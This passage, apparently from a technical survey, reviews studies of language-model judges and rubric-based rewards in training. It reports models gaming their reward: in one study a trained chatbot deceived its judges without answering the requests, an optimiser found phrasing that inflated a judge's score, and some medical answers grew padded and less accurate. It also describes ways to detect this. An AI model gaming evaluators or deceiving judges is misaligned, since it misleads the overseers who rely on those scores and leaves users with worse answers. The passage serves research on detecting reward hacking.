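Some of the preference for formatting may be justified, since two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. But the annotators rated only 30 pairs, and four of the judges chose the formatted answer between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs.

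*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found hardly any length bias in 21 judges, and no judge's bias exceeded 0.011 on the MT-Bench benchmark. It cautions against generalising from that one setting. The contrast with Soumik's results suggests that the size of the bias depends heavily on the pairs being compared.

### Training against a judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a more accurate judge makes a better reward. They fine-tuned small judges to imitate a large one, trained chatbots on the small judges' grades and had the large judge grade the results.

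Judges that graded without reasoning beforehand failed at every size. The chatbots eventually got nearly the highest possible grade from the judge used in training, while their grades from the large judge fell. Using a bigger judge in training only delayed this. Neither a penalty for moving away from the starting model nor a rubric for the judge prevented it.

The chatbots trained on judges that reasoned first also got high grades from the large judge. Agreement on fixed data would not have predicted this difference, because a small reasoning judge agreed with the large judge slightly less (0.86) than the biggest non-reasoning judge did (0.88). But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of their best-scoring chatbot, they found it was deceiving the judges instead of answering the requests. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, it even beat a much stronger model in about 90% of creative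 writing comparisons.

A judge can also reintroduce the problems of word matching. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that found which phrasing a judge favoured. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without a real improvement.

### Training against rubrics

A rubric should leave a judge less freedom, because each criterion is specific. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical and scientific rubrics, with either a weak or a strong model checking the criteria. Three leading language models from different companies then graded the same answers independently. They agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

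With the weak checker, false matches became more common as training went on. Of the medical criteria that the checker had newly marked as met, all three independent judges rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. With the strong checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both checkers made the same types of error, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or mentioned a related but different idea. Meteor makes a similar error when it accepts *sauceboat* for *boat*.

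Even a perfect checker wouldn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out something important. Independent judges using the rubric preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong checker on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, so adding material usually raised the score and rarely lowered it. ROUGE recall has the same weakness because it also ignores surplus text.

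*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same effect in medical advice. Training raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long, but length wasn't the main cause, since cutting them by 42% didn't restore the score. The study attributes the drop to adding up criteria, which lets a model make up for missing the most important advice with several easier points. Deleting the key recommendation from answers lowered the reward by only 0.9 points.

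Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria, five on urgent care and five on general advice. An answer that meets all but one in each group, and whose missed urgent-care criterion is telling the patient to call an ambulance, scores 0.8 under addition and 0 under grouping. An answer that meets all five on urgent care and nothing else scores 0.5 under both. Only grouping therefore ranks the safer answer higher. In the experiment, a version of this method that also gives no credit for a group when the answer has certain serious faults raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

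### When people agree with the judge

Studies that asked people to compare the outputs are more encouraging, though none concerns medical advice. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators preferred a rubric-trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts likewise preferred the trained model's research plan in 70.0% of their judgments.

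*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports preferences from both language-model judges and people. The majority of four judges preferred the trained model's answer in 63.3% of pairs and the original model's in 13.3%. People preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% and the original's in 8.7%. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained model 83% of the time and people 85%, so the judges differed from people mainly in declaring fewer ties. The study was small, and the annotators were not experts.

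These results fit those of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which judges without a rubric mostly preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, but not in medicine. A story can make up for a weak description with good dialogue, but medical advice may be useless if it omits the most important recommendation.

### What an independent judge can detect

Independent judges can show when training has stopped helping. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. If two judges score the same text, quality cancels out of the difference:

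$$J_1 - J_2 = (B_1 - B_2) + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)$$

A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit one judge, but a constant bias B doesn't matter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this gap every 20 training steps. Such a check would have helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, where the weak checker's rewards kept rising but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

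Checking one judge with another fails if the two share errors, as with held-out metrics. Liu and colleagues' chatbot, for example, deceived the large judge too. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that errors that fooled two judges also partly fooled a judge from another family, while errors that fooled a smaller judge hardly fooled it.

More careful grading can also help. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded suspicious answers under stricter instructions, and their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

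A stronger judge isn't always necessary. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three judges of different strengths as sources of reward and found that the resulting models were similar in quality. It attributed this to rubrics that even the smallest judge could apply reliably.

### Judges and overlap metrics for open-ended text

Despite these failures, judges are usually more useful than overlap metrics when good answers can differ completely. Dubois and colleagues point out that even BERTScore struggles here, because it is hard to collect references that cover all the good answers. Caglayan and colleagues found that, in conversation, a single stock question got over half the BLEU score of a real system. A judge can detect that such a question ignores the previous remark, and can give credit for a good reply that matches no reference.

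A judge can also apply criteria that word counts can't express, such as whether an answer states an urgent warning clearly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that judges agreed better with human preferences when they had a rubric for the question. Its rubric method also worked slightly better as a reward than scores from a judge with a reference answer.

Language-model judges may have a smaller advantage over BLEU when good references are available. In Chang and colleagues' test, BLEU with good references agreed with people's choices almost as often as reward models did. The best judge Soumik tested agreed with people 71.0% of the time, but this figure can't be compared directly with BLEU's because it comes from different data and includes ties.

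BLEU can also complement a judge, as it can a learned metric. The answers that Liu and colleagues' judges overrated would probably have shared few phrases with a good reference. If BLEU falls sharply while the judge's score rises, someone should therefore read the outputs.
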